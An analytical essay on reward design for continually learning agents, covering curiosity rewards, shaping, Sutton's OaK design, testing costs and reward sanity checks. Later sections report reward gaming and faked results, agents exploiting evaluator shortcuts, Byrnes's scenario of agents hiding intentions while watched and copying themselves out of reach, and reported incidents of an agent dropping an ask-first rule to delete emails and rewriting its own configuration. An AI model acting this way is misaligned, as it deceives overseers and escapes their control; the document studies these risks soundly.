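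Other commenters doubted that the idea would carry over to machines. A language model has no obvious boundary between beliefs and desires. One commenter suggested confining the reward's updates to a chosen part of the network, but pointed out that nobody knows whether a suitable part exists or how to create one without making the model worse. Another accepted that a brain might read its own thoughts this way for simple spatial tasks, such as moving an object, but not for anything as complicated as caring about another mind. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) defends this research but accepts that it would be bad if leading companies adopted the methods and broke their own safety tools.

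Commenters on *We need a field of Reward Function Design* also questioned how much the human example proves. Byrnes had argued for studying brains partly because a person can learn to drive with a week of practice and very little instruction, while self-driving cars took experts 15 years and billions of dollars. The commenters replied that the learner has already spent more than a decade watching people drive, on roads that engineers have redesigned for human drivers over a century. Similarly, if people are kind partly because of their upbringing and the laws they live under, copying the brain's reward function might not be enough to make an agent kind. Byrnes accepts that surroundings matter, at least in extreme cases such as children who grow up without human contact.

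Byrnes's approach could eventually be combined with Silver and Sutton's. A commenter on *Reward Function Design* suggested using simulations to search for good reward functions. Byrnes replied that theory first has to identify a set of candidates that includes some good ones, and that trial and error would then be the natural way to find the right settings. His reason is that people's innate drives vary in strength, and he thinks an extreme setting of almost any drive leads to serious psychological trouble. An upper level that learns from feedback could do some of that tuning. But settings that work in a test may not work outside it. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that feels compassion for other AIs but none for people.

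## How should the drive to learn be combined with usefulness to people?

A reward for outcomes and a reward for learning fail in different ways, so an obvious plan is to use both. Rewarding the laboratory robot for living cultures gives it little reason to learn once nearly all of them survive. That reward also doesn't help on the first day, when the robot can't keep a single culture alive and earns zero whatever it tries. A reward for learning gives the robot a reason to learn in both periods, but it may learn about something useless to people, such as the pitch of the freezer's compressor.

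Atari games show both problems. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compared an agent trained only on the game's score with a curious agent that also earned a reward for seeing unfamiliar screens. The curious agent did far better in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare. It did much worse in James Bond because it kept exploring when there were plenty of points to collect. Across 61 games, it had a 49% chance of outscoring the other agent, so adding curiosity was about as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

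### Four rules and one example

Write i for how much the robot would learn from an activity and u for how useful the result would be to people now. Suppose the robot can spend next week in one of four ways, with these invented scores:

| Activity | i | u | i + u | i × u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the flickering sensor (noise) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning to predict the compressor's pitch (trivia) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
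| Learning how humidity affects the balance (stepping stone) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Getting better at spotting failing cultures (useful skill) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 |

The most common rule is a weighted sum, i + wu. With equal weights, the robot studies the compressor. If w is above 1.8, it works on the cultures. It never studies the balance, whatever the value of w, because it learns more from the compressor and neither is currently useful.

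If the reward is the product i × u, the robot ignores the compressor and works on the cultures. OMNI uses a similar rule, multiplying the learning progress on boring tasks by 0.001. But the product is zero for anything without a present use, so the robot never studies the balance. It is also zero for a skill the robot has fully mastered, because i is then zero. A laboratory that used this rule would need a separate reward for doing the work.

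Under a constraint, the robot must learn as much as it can while staying useful enough. If every activity must have a usefulness of at least 0.5, only the cultures qualify. If usefulness only has to average 0.25 over the week, the robot can spend half the week on the cultures and the other half on the compressor, where it learns most.

The remaining rule limits curiosity to subproblems that serve the main task. If accurate weighing is one such subproblem, the robot gets credit for learning about the balance and none for learning about the compressor, so it studies the balance. But this works only because a person or part of the program has already determined that accurate weighing will matter.

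If predicted usefulness replaces present usefulness, and the prediction for the balance is 0.5 while the other scores stay the same, the balance wins under all three rules, so the forecast matters more than the choice of rule. The product for the balance becomes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, well above the 0.05 for the cultures. Its equal sum is 1.1, against 1 for the compressor. It also now meets a constraint of 0.5, and it teaches more than the cultures do.

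The rules differ in how much forecast error they tolerate. The product still picks the balance if the forecast for it is only 0.09, while the sum picks it only if that forecast is above 0.4. But even the product fails if the forecast for the compressor rises from 0 to 0.31.

### Why usefulness is hard to forecast

A value function already forecasts later reward. It works well in chess because the agent plays millions of games and sees how each one ends. The laboratory robot has only one lifetime to learn from, and it may wait years to find out whether something it learned was useful.

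The delay also shrinks the forecast benefit. Suppose the laboratory will take on a weighing assay in 1,000 days. With a discount factor of 0.999 per day, the benefit is worth 37% of its full value today. With a factor of 0.99, it is worth about 0.004%, which gives the robot almost no reason to pursue it. By choosing a discount factor, a designer therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing, how far in the future a stepping stone's benefit can be.

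The robot's evidence will be one-sided too. If it never studies the balance, it will never find out that doing so would have saved an assay. Even if it studies the balance and the assay succeeds, it still has to work out whether this lesson made the difference. Some lessons are useful only together. Knowing how humidity affects the balance may be worthless until the robot can also control the humidity, so the forecast usefulness of either lesson alone would be zero.

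Much of the answer also depends on people, since the laboratory might win a grant, lose its yeast specialist or buy a better balance. A language model or a panel of experts could make the forecast, but the experts in the study of research proposals could hardly predict the results of projects designed to take three months. If the robot earns its reward when the forecast is made, it has an incentive to make its favourite subjects look promising, and nobody can check the forecast for years.

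### Adjusting the weight during training

Chen and colleagues leave the forecasting to the task's own reward and adjust the weight on curiosity automatically. Their constraint is that a curious agent must earn as much task reward as the best agent that pursues nothing else. Nobody knows that amount in advance, so their method, EIPO, trains two policies side by side. One maximises the task reward alone. The other maximises

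(1 + α) × task reward + curiosity reward,

and α changes according to

α ← α − β × (J_curious − J_task),

where J is an estimate of the task reward each policy collects and β sets the speed of adjustment. If the curious policy earns 8 points and the other earns 10, α rises by 2β and the task counts for more. If the curious policy is ahead, α falls and curiosity counts for more.

They tested this in a small maze where an agent earned a point for every step it spent at a spot near the top. Objects in a corridor at the bottom moved to new places in every episode, so there was always something unfamiliar to see. An agent with a fixed weighted sum was distracted by the corridor and did worse than an agent without curiosity. EIPO did best. Its α fell at first, which encouraged exploration, and rose after the agent had found the points.

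In the 61 Atari games, EIPO had a 65% chance of outscoring the agent without curiosity and a 59% chance of outscoring one whose curiosity faded on a fixed schedule. The right schedule evidently depends on the game. In most games α rose during training, but in Carnival it fell late on, when the score also jumped. This counts against any formula that moves every agent steadily from curiosity to the task.

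EIPO's advantage came mostly from preventing curiosity from lowering scores. In the games where curiosity helps, its average score was only slightly higher than that from simply adding the curiosity and task rewards, and the difference was far smaller than the uncertainty. Its gains were also less consistent when Chen and colleagues tried a different curiosity reward. They point out that the method can't be better than the curiosity reward it is balancing.

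The bigger problem is that a lifelong learner has only one life. An Atari agent can play the same game thousands of times, so picking up a key can eventually earn credit for the door it opens. If the robot spends a week on the balance, it may lose some cultures now, and it has no repeated lives to link that week to a later gain. The rule for α would then treat the week as a distraction and make another such week less likely.

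### Rewards that cancel out

Curiosity is one case of reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to help an agent learn its main task. Potential-based shaping is a way to do this without changing which behaviour is best. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that gives each situation a number, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from situation s to s′. Over T steps, the discounted extras add up to

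[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + ⋯ = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

When the discounted extra rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential Φ is bounded, the first term approaches zero as the agent's life gets longer. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), is the same whatever the agent does, so the extra rewards can't change which plan is best.

Suppose the potential is 1 if the robot knows how the compressor's pitch behaves and 0 if it doesn't, and γ is 0.99. When the robot learns the pattern, it earns 0.99. It then loses 0.01 at every later step while it keeps the knowledge. The discounted losses add up to exactly 0.99, so over an endless life the robot earns nothing from learning this trivia. With an ordinary reward for learning progress, the robot keeps the gain because no later losses offset it.

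The potential could also be the forecast of usefulness. When the robot learns about humidity and the forecast rises from 0 to 0.5, the robot would immediately get about half a point. If the laboratory later dropped its plans for the assay, the forecast would fall back to zero and the robot would lose half a point. That loss and the small losses in between would cancel the early reward, so an inflated forecast wouldn't increase the robot's total reward in the long run.

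The guarantee fails if the robot's life ends while the potential is still high. A robot that retires 100 steps after learning the compressor's pattern ends up with 0.37 extra points, because the remaining deductions never happen. The designer can fix this by setting the potential to zero at the end, which requires knowing when the life has ended. The guarantee can also fail if the designer leaves out the deductions or if the potential grows without limit, as it might if it counted everything the robot had learned.

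Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the best possible plan. It doesn't show that a limited learner will find that plan, or that the extra rewards will help it search. Singh and colleagues' simulated bird did so well because its reward for variety made up for its poor memory, and that reward was not designed to cancel out. Potential-based shaping also preserves every fault in the main reward, so if dyeing dead cells was the best way to earn the reward before shaping, it still is afterward.

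### Subproblems in Sutton's OaK design

Sutton's OaK architecture has the agent set its own subproblems. The name stands for "Options and Knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as calibrating the balance until its reading is steady. The knowledge is what the agent learns about where its options lead. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes five steps, which the laboratory robot might follow like this:

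1. It constructs a feature, a number that describes some aspect of its situation, such as how steady the balance is.
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature high.
3. It learns an option that solves the subtask.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts how long calibration takes, what it costs and how things stand afterwards.
5. It uses the model to plan, so it can consider "calibrate, then weigh the samples" without imagining each movement of its arm.

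All of this happens at once and never stops. New features can build on old ones, so the agent can form increasingly abstract ideas. According to the blogger galtay's write-up of Sutton's 2025 talk on the design, the agent also ranks its features, creates subproblems only for the highly ranked ones, and keeps records of how useful everything has been. In a 2026 lecture reported by The Tech, Sutton showed a video of a baby going from toy to toy, trying out what each could do. "We have to create our own sub-problems," he said, because nobody could build in all the possible ones.

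A baby's play looks like free curiosity, but one version of the subtasks keeps it on a short lead. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the main reward keep counting while the agent works on a subtask. When the agent stops, it also receives a stopping value,

z(s) = V(s) + (w̄ − w) × x(s),

where V(s) is the estimated value of the situation for the main task, x is the feature and w is the feature's current weight in that estimate. The bonus weight w̄ is one of the highest values that w has had.

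Suppose the feature is 1 when the balance is accurate and 0 otherwise. Its weight is now 0.1, but it was 0.8 when the laboratory weighed samples every day. An accurate balance therefore adds 0.8 to the stopping value. If the robot neglects the cultures while it calibrates and loses 0.9 in reward, it ends the subtask 0.1 worse off (ignoring discounting). If it calibrates at night and loses only 0.1, it ends 0.7 better off, so it learns to calibrate at night.

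Sutton and colleagues tested the idea in a 72-square grid of two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal in the second room and lost 1 point for each step on a patch along the direct route to the hallway. An agent with the subtask "reach the hallway by the shortest path" learned to cross the patch. With a reward-respecting subtask, it learned to go around it. Compared with planning with single steps alone, planning was much faster with the route around the patch and slower with the route across it.

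The size of the bonus still matters. When the researchers raised the bonus weight from 1 to 100, the agent again went straight through the patch, similar to how too large a curiosity bonus outweighs the task reward in a weighted sum. In a larger grid with four rooms and unreliable movements, planning was again faster with reward-respecting options than with options created in three other ways. Planning with single steps eventually reached a slightly higher estimated value than planning with any of these options, though the researchers caution that these estimates may be too high.

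The bonus weight is a simple forecast of later usefulness, based on the assumption that what was valuable once may be valuable again. This is sensible for a laboratory that weighs samples only some of the time. But if accurate weighing has never mattered, the bonus weight has never been high, so there is no bonus. The method therefore doesn't prepare the robot for a kind of assay the laboratory has never tried. In these experiments, the researchers also chose the hallways as subgoals and set the bonus weights themselves. They call subtasks for attaining features perhaps the most novel and least proven of the paper's ideas.

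Much of the rest of OaK is unfinished. According to galtay, Sutton's grades for its parts ranged from "seems done" to "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal". On the podcast TalkRL, a researcher who had just heard the talk objected that OaK imposes a good deal of structure, although Sutton argues against building structure into agents. The structure Sutton wants to leave out is anything specific to a particular world, including any notion of what people find useful, so that notion has to come entirely from the main reward. If the main reward counts cheerful reports, a robot that sets itself reward-respecting subproblems will choose ones that help it write such reports.

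### Oak Lab

In July 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. The lab's "holy grail" is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. In November the lab announced a funding round led by Sequoia Capital, Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners. The amount is undisclosed, according to *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital* (Cole, 2026).

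Oak Lab's first research post is about noise. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, the standard training method adjusts all of a network's weights after each error, so the network learns noise along with the real pattern. The lab's method, NetworkIDBD, updates an older algorithm of Sutton's that gives every weight its own learning speed. Roughly, a weight learns faster if its recent corrections point in the same direction and slower if they cancel out. In the lab's tests, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern where noise overwhelmed the standard method.

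This addresses noise-fitting in the network rather than in the reward, so it would help an agent with any of the rewards discussed so far. It wouldn't stop the agent from learning trivia, such as how the compressor's pitch follows the weather, because that pattern is real and the corrections would agree.

Rich Sutton says catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, is "totally curable" (*Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode from Sequoia Capital, an investor in Sutton's Oak Lab). He also argues that generative AI imitates well but can't make real discoveries because it can't evaluate its own outputs, and he wants agents that can (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*). These aims mostly concern how an agent should learn, and leave open what standard it should use to evaluate a discovery and whether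 people would share that standard.

### What keeps the learning going?

Oak Lab starts from Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis, which implies that an agent can't store a finished solution and does best by continuing to adjust a partial one.

For example, suppose a balance reads 2 milligrams too high in humid weather and 2 milligrams too low in dry weather, and the robot can remember only one correction. The best fixed correction is zero, which leaves an error of 2 milligrams every time. If the robot instead checks a reference weight after each weighing and updates its correction, only the first weighing after a change in weather is wrong, by 4 milligrams. With one change in every ten weighings, its average error is 0.4 milligrams. A robot with more memory could store both corrections, but according to the hypothesis there will always be something else it can't store.

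This helps a reward for usefulness, because new equipment, staff and strains of yeast will keep causing mistakes that ruin the laboratory's cultures, so the robot will always have some reason to go on learning. But the same argument applies to the order of the coats on the hooks, which changes with every new train timetable. The hypothesis explains why useful learning need never end, though it gives no reason to prefer useful learning to useless learning.

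*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the hypothesis by placing the agent inside its environment. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells that change by a fixed rule. A pattern of cells can carry out any computation, so it could be an agent, and the grid is always larger than the pattern.

They then define an objective for such an agent, which they call interactivity. Write K(x) for the length of the shortest program that produces x, and K(x | y) for the length when the program can also consult y. The agent's interactivity over its next T steps is

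K(future) − K(future | past),

where the past and future are the sequences of everything the agent observes and does. If the agent will repeat one action 1,000 times, a very short program describes its future with or without the past, and its interactivity is close to zero. If it will act on 1,000 coin flips, both terms are about 1,000 bits and the difference is again close to zero. The score is high when the future would take a long program to describe from scratch but a short one given the past. Lewandowski and colleagues compare this with Hughes and colleagues' balance of novelty and learnability, but here no human observer decides what counts.

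They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity and that more capacity always allows more interactivity. The exact definition also has a loophole. Suppose an agent that observes only its own actions acts out 1,000 coin flips, then repeats them in the same order. Its future is as complicated as any sequence of that length, but a short program can copy it from the past, so the agent scores nearly 1,000 bits for repeating noise.

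Nobody can compute the shortest program in general, so the working version uses prediction errors. The agent imagines its next steps and compares two predictors of its own behaviour, one frozen as it is now and one that keeps learning. If the frozen predictor's squared errors add up to 14 and the learning predictor's to 6, the score is 8. The agent changes its policy to raise this score. An agent whose predictor stops learning scores zero, since the two predictors are the same. The score also closes the loophole for a sequence that the frozen predictor already knows.

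In the experiment, the agent had no outside world and saw only its own actions. When its policy was a deep network with the usual nonlinear units, its interactivity collapsed and its actions lost all predictable structure. With a deep network of purely linear units, the agent sustained its interactivity. Widening that network helped a little, and adding layers helped a lot. The agent's actions formed a wave that kept changing, so a fixed linear rule could predict the next stretch but only a changing rule could predict the whole wave.

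The successful agent therefore learned without end while doing nothing but waving. That suits the experiment, which tested whether a learning algorithm can keep adapting. Lewandowski and colleagues also suggest using interactivity as an intrinsic reward alongside an ordinary task. Interactivity would then take the place of i in the combination rules, and a designer would still need a forecast of usefulness to keep the laboratory robot from waving its arm.

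They speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity could also learn any behaviour that requires no more than that level, including the behaviour that earns the most reward. If they are right, a laboratory could use the interactivity score before buying a robot to reject a learning algorithm that would stall in, say, its sixth year.

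## How could anyone test whether such a reward works?

To find out whether a reward leads to useful learning, a laboratory has to train robots with it and observe what they learn, which could take years.

### The cost of a comparison

Suppose a designer has 20 candidate rewards. Luck affects what any one robot learns, so the designer gives each reward to five robots that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. If each of the 100 robots runs for ten years, the comparison takes 1,000 robot-years. At one decision per second, that is about 316 million decisions per robot and about 32 billion in total. A simulator that ran 100 times faster than real time would need ten years on one machine, or about five weeks on 100 machines. Without a good simulator, the designer would need 100 robots and ten years.

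Five robots per reward isn't many, either. If scores under the same reward have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two averages of five has a standard error of 10 × √(2/5), or 6.3 points, so the designer could easily miss a real difference of 10 points. Picking the best of 20 rewards also tends to overstate how good the winner is. Even if all 20 were equally good, the winner would on average score about 8 points above its true average by luck, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

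Automatic searches take even more robot time. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, point out that an outer loop that uses calculus can need thousands of updates, each of which reruns the whole inner loop. One of their experiments used 5,000 updates. If each rerun were a ten-year robot life, that many would take 50,000 robot-years.

### Why short tests mislead

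Testing agents over shorter lives saves money but can pick the wrong candidate. Wu and colleagues call this short-horizon bias. They studied it in the choice of a learning rate, which sets how much a program changes its weights after each error.

For example, suppose the robot predicts how long each culture will live, and its error has two parts. One part comes from overreacting to the latest noisy result and equals 10 times the learning rate. The other comes from what the robot hasn't learned yet. It starts at 20 and shrinks by 1% times the learning rate at each step.

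| Learning rate | Error after 10 steps | Error after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1 | 10.1 |
| 0.1 | 20.8 | 13.1 |

A designer will choose the lower rate if they stop after 10 steps and the higher one if they wait for 500. Using the higher rate for 500 steps and then switching to the lower one works even better, removing most of the overreaction and leaving an error of about 1.1.

Wu and colleagues analysed a larger problem of this kind, with 1,000 dimensions and 250 steps. Choosing the settings at each step to minimise the error at the next gave a final loss of 63.86, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed settings and 4.25 for a schedule optimised for the final result. They also trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, a schedule tuned for the first 100 steps left a training loss more than 1,000 times that of a schedule tuned for all 20,000. In their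 model problem, the bias disappears if there is no noise or if the program can learn everything equally fast. Neither condition holds in a laboratory, where there is plenty of noise and some lessons take an hour while others take years.

These experiments tuned learning rates, not rewards, but a short test of a reward has a similar problem. If the laboratory takes on a weighing assay on day 1,000, a one-year trial will include the small loss of cultures from the week the robot spent studying humidity and the balance, but not the later benefit. The rewards that best prepare a robot for the future will therefore score lower. A value function could estimate the score after the trial ends, as in Zheng and colleagues' method, but only if earlier lifetimes have shown how such weeks affect later results.

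### Rewards that suit only one learner

Most designers work by trial and error rather than formal search. They write a reward, watch an agent learn, adjust the reward and try again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward this way.

The researchers tested the consequences in a small game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent spends 200 steps in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at every step. Its true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. A reward function in this game is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

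Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 of these reward functions, ranked the functions by true score, then changed the learner's settings and ranked them again. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order both times, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12 when they changed the discount factor, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate. They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions and got correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since each score was an average of only ten runs. With one reward function, for example, the average score was at first 232,055 for one algorithm and 107 for another. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so luck had exaggerated the gap, but it was still very large.

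Next, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the game. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the submitted rewards encoded the task correctly. Only 14 did when the food and water were in opposite corners, so 53% of the experts failed to specify a very simple task.

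The researchers also looked for overfitting, which here means tuning a reward so closely to one learner that it works badly with others. Of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy case, 15 (68%) had rejected a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One person rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031. The test didn't use the participants' own algorithms and settings, so it's unclear how many of the 15 had tuned their reward to their own learner and how many had chosen badly.

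A common mistake was to rate how good each situation was and forget that rewards add up. One expert gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. The agent's best plan was then to stay at the water and drink forever. Similarly, a small reward for every trouble-free hour could keep a laboratory's robot doing jobs it had already mastered.

All this took place in one small grid, and Singh and colleagues showed with a simulated bird that a reward that depends on the learner isn't always a mistake. But a robot that works for ten years will change as it learns, and the laboratory will probably update its software, so a reward that suited the robot in its first year may not suit it five years later.

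### Eight checks

Some faults in a reward function can be found before any robot starts learning. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight sanity checks for reward functions. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to the laboratory.

| Possible fault | How the laboratory could check |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Separate the outcomes it wants from any reward for behaviour that should lead to them |
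| Wrong preferences | Describe two weeks that everyone would rank the same way, and see whether the reward agrees |
| Wrong attitude to risk | Calculate what chance of disaster the reward would accept |
| Loopholes | When the robot misbehaves, calculate whether it earned more than it would have by behaving well |
| Missing outcomes | List what people care about that the reward ignores, such as the biologists' time |
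| Outcomes counted twice | See whether two terms, such as novelty and learning progress, pay for the same lesson |
| Trial-and-error design | Ask whether the designer tuned the reward by watching one agent learn |
| Incomplete description | Write down the reward, the discount factor, the length of a step and what ends an episode |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, and failing any of the others is a warning. Knox and colleagues tried the checks on published rewards for self-driving cars. For nine of these, they could calculate the total reward for whole trips. Seven of the nine gave more reward to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked.

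The check on risk compares a safe option with a gamble. If G is the total reward, the agent is indifferent between them when

G(safe) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(disaster),

where p is the chance of success. None of the nine driving rewards required a car to crash less often than a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 (though one of the nine was for a racing game).

A reward that adds learning to usefulness can easily fail this check. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for each living culture and 20 points for learning how the freezer behaves when its settings change. If it leaves the freezer alone, 39 cultures survive and it earns 39 points. If it experiments, it earns 59 points when the cultures survive and 20 when they all thaw, because it learns just as much either way. If p is the probability that the cultures survive, the two choices have the same expected reward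 when 59p + 20(1 − p) = 39, which gives p ≈ 0.49. The robot would therefore accept a 50% chance of killing every culture. The designer can calculate this without running the robot.

Other checks are harder to apply to an endless learner. Knox and colleagues recommend stating the true reward separately from any shaping and reporting both totals, but nobody can fully state the true reward for a robot that should discover things its owners don't yet know they want. The check on preferences needs people to agree, and they wouldn't do so about the week spent on the balance until the assay arrived. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says nobody can check by hand whether a reward encourages any unwanted behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. It found no automatic framework for doing this and suggests starting from existing programs that generate dangerous traffic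 scenarios. A laboratory could try something similar with spills and power cuts.

### Exams and examiners

Even if a reward passes these checks, somebody still has to score what the robot learns. A fixed exam will eventually leave out the most interesting part. An exam written in the robot's first year covers only what its writers knew then, and an open-ended system, as Hughes and colleagues define it, will eventually go beyond what an observer who has stopped learning knows.

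One way around this is to grade the evidence instead of the answer. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) gives an agent a neutral scientific objective and a fixed set of data, and hides the conclusions that earlier researchers drew from them. A program scores how well the agent supports its own claims, using 29 items in six dimensions. Null results and counterexamples earn credit just as positive findings do. Researchers can repeat the scoring for every new version of an agent without human graders. This would reward the robot for sound work on questions with no known answer, but a careful study of the compressor's pitch could presumably score well too.

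Agents can also exploit an automatic exam. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports that when agents on long AI research tasks departed from standard solutions, they used evaluator-specific shortcuts much more often than novel approaches. Real tasks with expert reviewers are harder to exploit in this way, but *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) concedes that these tasks can't cleanly rank agents. Evaluators run them only a few times, and the differences between runs can exceed the differences between agents. The information available to agents also grows, so results from different years won't be comparable.

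The people who test the reward may be the same people whose judgement trained it. If the laboratory's biologists rate sample reports to train a reward model and then grade the robot's work, any mistake they consistently make will look like success. OMNI-EPIC's count of new tasks had a similar weakness, as did the textbook scores in the search for a sense of mathematical interest.

A reward model can make few errors on test data it hasn't seen and still lead an agent to behave far worse than it could have, as Fluri, Lang and Abate (2024) explain in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. This happens mainly because training the agent changes which situations come up. Suppose a model judges 990 of 1,000 sample reports correctly but greatly overrates ten that are fluent and empty. Its accuracy is 99%, but an agent that maximises its ratings will learn to write reports like those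 ten. Fluri and colleagues prove that a low enough expected error does rule out a bad result, but an error rate that looks low may not be low enough.

### Can designers correct the reward as they go?

Perhaps a reward doesn't have to pass a test in advance, because people can fix it when something goes wrong. In The Decoder's article on their plan, *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Silver and Sutton suggest that agents in constant contact with the world could learn to recognise unintended consequences and adjust. They also expect slow real-world trials, such as medical studies, to hold back reckless progress.

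In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes agrees that correction works today and calls it "the usual agent debugging loop". Developers train an agent and see what it does. If they don't like the result, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. For example, if the laboratory's robot dyes dead cells to make them look alive, the biologists can add a test that dye doesn't fool.

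Byrnes argues that this will eventually fail because a good planner allows for obstacles, just as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. If developers switch off or edit agents that pursue the wrong goal, they are an obstacle to any such agent. A capable enough agent would therefore behave well while it was being watched, hide its intentions and perhaps copy itself somewhere out of reach. From then on, good behaviour in a test would no longer be evidence of a good goal. Before that point, the agents would keep getting more impressive and more profitable. Byrnes expects some warning signs, such as an agent that tries to hide something and fails, but he thinks developers would train those signs away with the same loop and believe they had solved the problem.

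The commenter who thought developers would have to solve specification gaming to make further progress imagined a company that sets a million AI researchers to work on improving AI. In this scenario, each patch to the researchers' rewards works for a while, then the gaming returns in a new form, and progress stops until somebody finds a lasting solution. That solution could also help give agents the right goals. On this view, companies will have to pass the tests that matter most for safety just to keep improving their AI.

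Byrnes replied that his proposed delayed reward button would deal with any fault people eventually notice, and that a fault they never notice won't stop anyone from making money. Another commenter thought the outcome depended on when the patches stop working. If they fail before AI can automate AI research, companies have to invest in a real solution, and if they fail long afterwards, AI may already have helped to find one. The dangerous case is in between, when AI can speed up its own development but can't yet be trusted with safety research. Another objection was that companies haven't learned from their failures so far.

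The first commenter's argument is convincing for cheating that people notice, since a robot that fakes its results is of little use to a laboratory. But it covers hidden cheating only if the same methods stop both kinds, and a penalty for faked results may only teach a robot to fake the ones that are hard to check. Byrnes explains why correction should fail for an agent that can plan around it, but he doesn't establish how capable such an agent must be, or that the change will be as sudden as he expects. A laboratory could reasonably rely on correction for a robot that doesn't know how its owners monitor it, but a good record with that robot would be weak evidence about a much more capable one.

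### Results that go out of date

Even without deception, a test result may stop being accurate as an agent keeps learning. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes between what the designer wants, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agent pursues. Evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction, but it produced people who want sex and use contraception. So a laboratory can test its reward thoroughly and still be wrong about what its robot will later want.

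They don't regard every such gap as a failure. In their view, much of what people value, including justice and creativity, exists because humans went beyond what evolution rewarded. They conclude that an open-ended search may conflict with the usual aim of tying an agent closely to its designer's goals. The point about human history is fair, but it gives a laboratory no reason to expect that its own robot would depart from its reward in good ways.

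Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, express the problem of timing in a formula. Let M be what an observer knows at time t, and h(A) the harm done by some later product A of the system. The estimated risk is

R(A) = E[h(A) | M],

and the product passes if R(A) is no greater than a threshold ε. A later product can exceed ε even though an earlier one passed, and novelty makes this more likely because the later products are the ones the observer understands least.

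They cite two reported incidents with an agent program called OpenClaw. In the first, the agent was working through a user's inbox when its memory filled up. It discarded an instruction to ask before acting and began deleting emails. A short test could easily have missed this, because the memory has to fill up first. In the second, the agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. These are news reports, not experiments, and the agents involved were not fully open-ended.

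Sheth and colleagues therefore want evaluation to be continuous, with benchmarks that change as the system does. But a rising score may then only mean that the benchmarks got easier. A laboratory could keep one part of them fixed for comparison and renew the rest. Sheth and colleagues also argue that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety always makes the third worse. That seems too strong, because they accept elsewhere that open-ended methods can improve safety by generating difficult test cases for other models.

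### A test made from published parts

A designer could combine methods from these studies into one test in a simulated laboratory. The noise could come from a television like the one in Burda and colleagues' maze. The trivia could be an endless supply of regularities like the compressor's pitch, similar to the boring tasks that Zhang and colleagues added to Crafter.

Testing whether the robot learns stepping stones, which become useful only later, takes more care. In half of the simulated laboratories, a weighing assay would arrive after 10, 100 or 1,000 days and make knowledge of the balance valuable. In the other half, the assay would never arrive, so that a robot that learned everything indiscriminately would not pass. The robot would also need a clue about which kind of laboratory it is in, such as a grant application in the shared files. Without a clue, it could prepare for the right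 future only by luck, whatever its reward.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest two further parts of a test. One is to copy an agent partway through its life and run the copies with different random seeds. If the copies end up learning very different things, one agent learning well is weak evidence that the reward works. The other is to train agents in one simulator and test them in a second, more accurate one, which stands in for the real world at much lower cost.

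| Change | Result that would count against the reward |
|---|---|
| Add more noise | The robot learns fewer useful skills |
| Add more learnable trivia | Trivia take up more of its time, and useful skills suffer |
| Introduce the assay after a delay | The robot is no better prepared than one rewarded only for living cultures |
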